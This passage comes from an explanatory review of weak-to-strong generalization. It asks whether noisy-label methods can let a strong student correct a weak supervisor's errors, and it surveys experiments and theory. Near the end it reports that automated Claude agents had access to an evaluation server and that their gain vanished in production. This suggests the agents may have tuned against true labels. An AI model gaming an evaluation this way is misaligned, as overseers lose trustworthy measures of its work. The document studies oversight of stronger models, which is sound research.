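They tested how much the second difference matters by comparing sets of labels with the same accuracy. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier on a language model's internal representation of science questions, and its supervisor was the same kind of classifier restricted to some of the features. The student could therefore reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, and it did hardly better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead used true labels and randomly flipped as many as the supervisor had got wrong, the student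 was far more accurate than the labels.

The most informative case was a mixture of the two, with random flips added to the supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

On the full language tasks, the researchers flipped labels in several other ways, again keeping their accuracy equal, and the results varied widely. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, the student began to copy the errors much sooner than it did with a real weak model's labels. With random flips, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

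### The assumptions one by one

Transition-matrix methods assume that errors do not depend on the input, given the class. This assumption fails for weak models because their labels are a function of the input. An average matrix for the weak model would be easy to compute, but it would apply the same error rates to easy and hard questions of the same class, and the labels alone are not enough to identify a separate matrix for each example. Unlike most annotators, weak models supply a probability with every label. Burns and colleagues found these probabilities typically well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the labels given with 70% confidence are right. Such probabilities are close to the confidence scores that make example-dependent noise tractable. However, calibration holds on average over all the labels with that confidence, so the wrong 30% may not be random to the student and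 may share a feature that it can detect.

Co-teaching assumes that the user knows the noise rate, or at least how many examples to drop. In the OpenAI experiment, researchers can measure the weak model's accuracy with clean labels. People supervising a superhuman system could measure their own accuracy only on questions they can check, which are the easier ones. Even a correct overall noise rate may mislead if the errors are concentrated in one class. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), on separating real astronomical events from image artefacts, notes that co-teaching ranks the whole batch together, so it may discard informative examples of real events when the noise is mostly in the artefact class.

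Plain training works only if the correct label is in the majority for each kind of input, as Zhu and colleagues showed. A weak model with 60% accuracy might be right on 65% of the easy half of the questions and 55% of the hard half. With enough data, a student that cannot distinguish the questions within each half would learn the majority label for each half and get everything right. If the weak model is instead right on 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, its accuracy is still 60%, but the same student would get the whole hard half wrong and score 50%, below the weak model.

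More data cannot help in that second case. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. They found signs of this even with limited data. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy on the reward data often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

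Small-loss selection assumes that wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024), on finding defects in sewer footage, states this assumption explicitly. A weak model's mistakes often violate it, because the weak model is itself a network that has learned the simplest patterns in the data. For example, a small model might label every film review containing "bad" as negative. If 100 of 1,000 such reviews say "not bad at all", the student still quickly learns to associate "bad" with "negative", because all 1,000 labels fit that pattern. The 100 wrong labels then have a low loss, so selection keeps them. It would also keep the wrong labels on faint pneumonias that a reader usually calls healthy.

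The student in this example starts with no knowledge of language. A large pretrained model already represents the difference between "bad" and "not bad", so the crude rule may be harder for it to adopt than the correct one. The measurements support this to some extent, since larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier on DINOv2 features probably benefits in a similar way. A low loss on a weak model's label is therefore evidence about the label only if we know what the student could do before it saw any labels.

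### Theories of when the student wins

Several theoretical papers try to identify when a student will correct errors in its labels. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), this can happen if the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, for instance because each mislabelled example lies among correctly labelled neighbours. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and attributes the main limits on its performance to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to be accurate on new data and well calibrated, and the student must not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

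Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher, which they call the misfit:

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon.$$

If an X-ray has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia, a weak model might predict 40% or 80% with equal probability, depending on its training sample. Its average squared error is $(0.3^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.05$. A student that predicts the average, 60%, has a squared error of 0.01. The difference of 0.04 is exactly the misfit, since the student's prediction is always 0.2 away from its teacher's and $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

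In this ideal case, the residual $\epsilon$ is zero because the student predicts the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough student approaches this ideal in a form of linear regression with more parameters than data. In other settings nobody can compute the average, so they suggest training several teachers to approximate it.

The example also shows the limit of the account. The student removes only the part of the error that varies from one weak model to the next. The remaining 0.01 arises because the weak models' predictions are too low on average. If every possible weak model predicted 40%, the student would also learn 40%, and both the misfit and the gain would be zero. Faint pneumonias that all weak models miss contribute to this remaining error.

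Oh, Song and Yun (2025) explain in *From Linear to Nonlinear* how a student can learn something its teacher cannot. Their artificial images contain easy features, hard features and random noise. Each hard feature occurs in two opposite forms that indicate the same class. The contributions of the two forms cancel in a linear model, so the weak teacher, which is linear, never learns them. The student is a two-layer network and can learn both forms.

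In their experiment, 40% of the images have only easy features, 30% have both easy and hard features, and 30% have only hard features. The weak model labels the first two groups almost perfectly and guesses on the third, which gives it 85.1% accuracy. The student can learn the hard features from the images that have both kinds, because their labels are almost all correct. About 75% of all images with hard features are labeled correctly. The condition that correct labels form a majority therefore holds for these images as a whole, but not for the ones with only hard features.

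The outcome depended on the amount of data:

- With 75 weakly labelled images, the student memorized the noise and did no better than the weak model.
- With 2,000, it also fitted all the labels but learned the features well enough to beat the weak model.
- With 20,000, its test accuracy became almost perfect early in training, while it still got the mislabelled training images "wrong". Then it began to fit them and its accuracy fell back.

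Oh and colleagues prove the early success in the last case. They argue only informally that the later decline happens because, once the student fits the correct labels, the wrong labels on the hard images dominate and make it forget the hard features. This matches the two stages in the proof for random label flips that RIKEN researchers co-wrote.

That agreement depends on how the weak model errs. The weak model guesses on hard images, so half of those labels are right. If it got all of them wrong, only 30 of the 60 images with a hard feature would be correctly labelled, and the labels would no longer favour the right reading of the feature. The gains were also smaller on handwritten digits that the researchers had partly dimmed to make some of them hard. The student was 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500.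 Student accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so this rise and fall is at best weak evidence of a trend.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a negative result in a different setting. They assume that a pretrained model can already answer in several ways and that aligning it only changes how often it uses each. The weak model's answers indicate which way of answering is wanted, but they also contain biases. In this framework, training on the weak answers is inconsistent, meaning some error remains however much data there is.

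The same is true of label refinement, where the strong model reads the weak answers and writes better ones. Suppose people want brief answers 80% of the time and detailed ones 20%, and the strong model misreads the wanted style one time in ten. Then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the refined answers are brief. More questions make this estimate more precise but don't move it toward 80%. The misreading rates act as a transition matrix, and anyone who knew them could recover the 80%. Somerstep and colleagues construct a consistent procedure based on separating a mixture into its components, but they call it idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

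A student trained with an inconsistent method can still match or beat its teacher, but it never reaches the ceiling. In the researchers' own test on school mathematics problems, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained no reasoning ability from training on weaker models' answers. Training on refined answers has worked better, but not as well as training on answers from a capable model.

### Noisy-label tools on weak labels

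Burns and colleagues tried several existing methods without fully tuning them. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Generalized cross-entropy, a loss function designed to tolerate label noise, did not help, and neither did stronger regularization or adding random noise to the weak labels to make them harder to copy. They do not report trying co-teaching or transition matrices.

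Selecting labels by confidence has a drawback even if every selected label is right, because the confident labels are mostly on easy questions. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Results were better on language tasks, where large models trained on easy examples often did well.

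Early stopping gave limited gains. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point as judged by the true labels recovered about 15 points more of the gap than training to the end. Choosing the stopping point with held-out weak labels gave only about a third of that improvement, so a supervisor's own labels are a poor guide to when the student starts copying the supervisor.

Weighting labels by the weak model's confidence is gentler than selecting them. Xu and colleagues do this by adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. If the weak model gives "yes" the probability $p$ and the student gives it $q$, the reverse loss is

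$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this equals $\ln 2$ whatever the student answers, so an undecided label has no influence, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would pull the student towards 50%. With this loss, the pull towards "yes" is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.4 at $p=0.6$ and 2.2 at $p=0.9$. Xu and colleagues report that combining the two losses consistently improved their students. The combination cannot help with confident mistakes in the labels, which get the most weight.

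Another approach uses several weak supervisors and looks at where they agree. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model that scores individual steps in reasoning about cells, such as whether suppressing one gene affects another. A language model judges each step with three different sets of background information. Other models try to complete the reasoning from that step, and the method counts how often they reach the right answer. It then records how much these supervisors agree on the step and on the 20 most similar steps.

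This sorts the steps into four groups, and the sampling aims to draw equally from each. Chan and colleagues found that training mainly on steps where everyone agrees also hinders the student, because those steps are mostly trivial. They report competitive results with fewer weakly labelled steps. However, the judges and the completion test both use the true final answer, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have. The supervisors can also agree on a mistake they all share, and three of them are the same model with different prompts.

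In a 2026 experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and its teacher had 0.5 billion. Nine instances of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours combined, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that automating such research is already practical.

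But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production and that the agents had access to an evaluation server. If the server scored their attempts against true labels, the agents were tuning on clean labels, as many partial-label papers had done. Burns and colleagues admit that they also checked repeatedly against true labels, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

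The RIKEN team has played little visible part in this research, which comes mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities in China, South Korea and the United States. The clearest link is that *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites the team's 2022 textbook. The team's alignment papers, on importance weighting and specialists' partial answers, address other problems.

### How much the older field has solved

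Two results support the argument that noisy-label learning has solved part of the problem. Burns and colleagues show that their confidence loss can be rewritten as cross-entropy against a blend of the weak label and the student's own rounded answer, and they note that this is a form of bootstrapping, which Reed and colleagues proposed for label noise in 2014. The method with the largest gains on language tasks thus applies an existing noisy-label technique to a more capable student. In the mixture experiment, ordinary training removed the random part of the errors without any special technique.

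Whether a label error looks random depends on the student. An error that a small network cannot predict may be obvious to a larger one, and future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the weak model's prediction to every question, making it trivial to copy. Plain training then recovered 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% before. With the confidence loss, recovery fell from about 80% to 5%, with large differences between tasks. They consider easier imitation a major reason their main results may be too optimistic.

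The part of the problem that noisy-label methods solve will therefore probably shrink as students improve.
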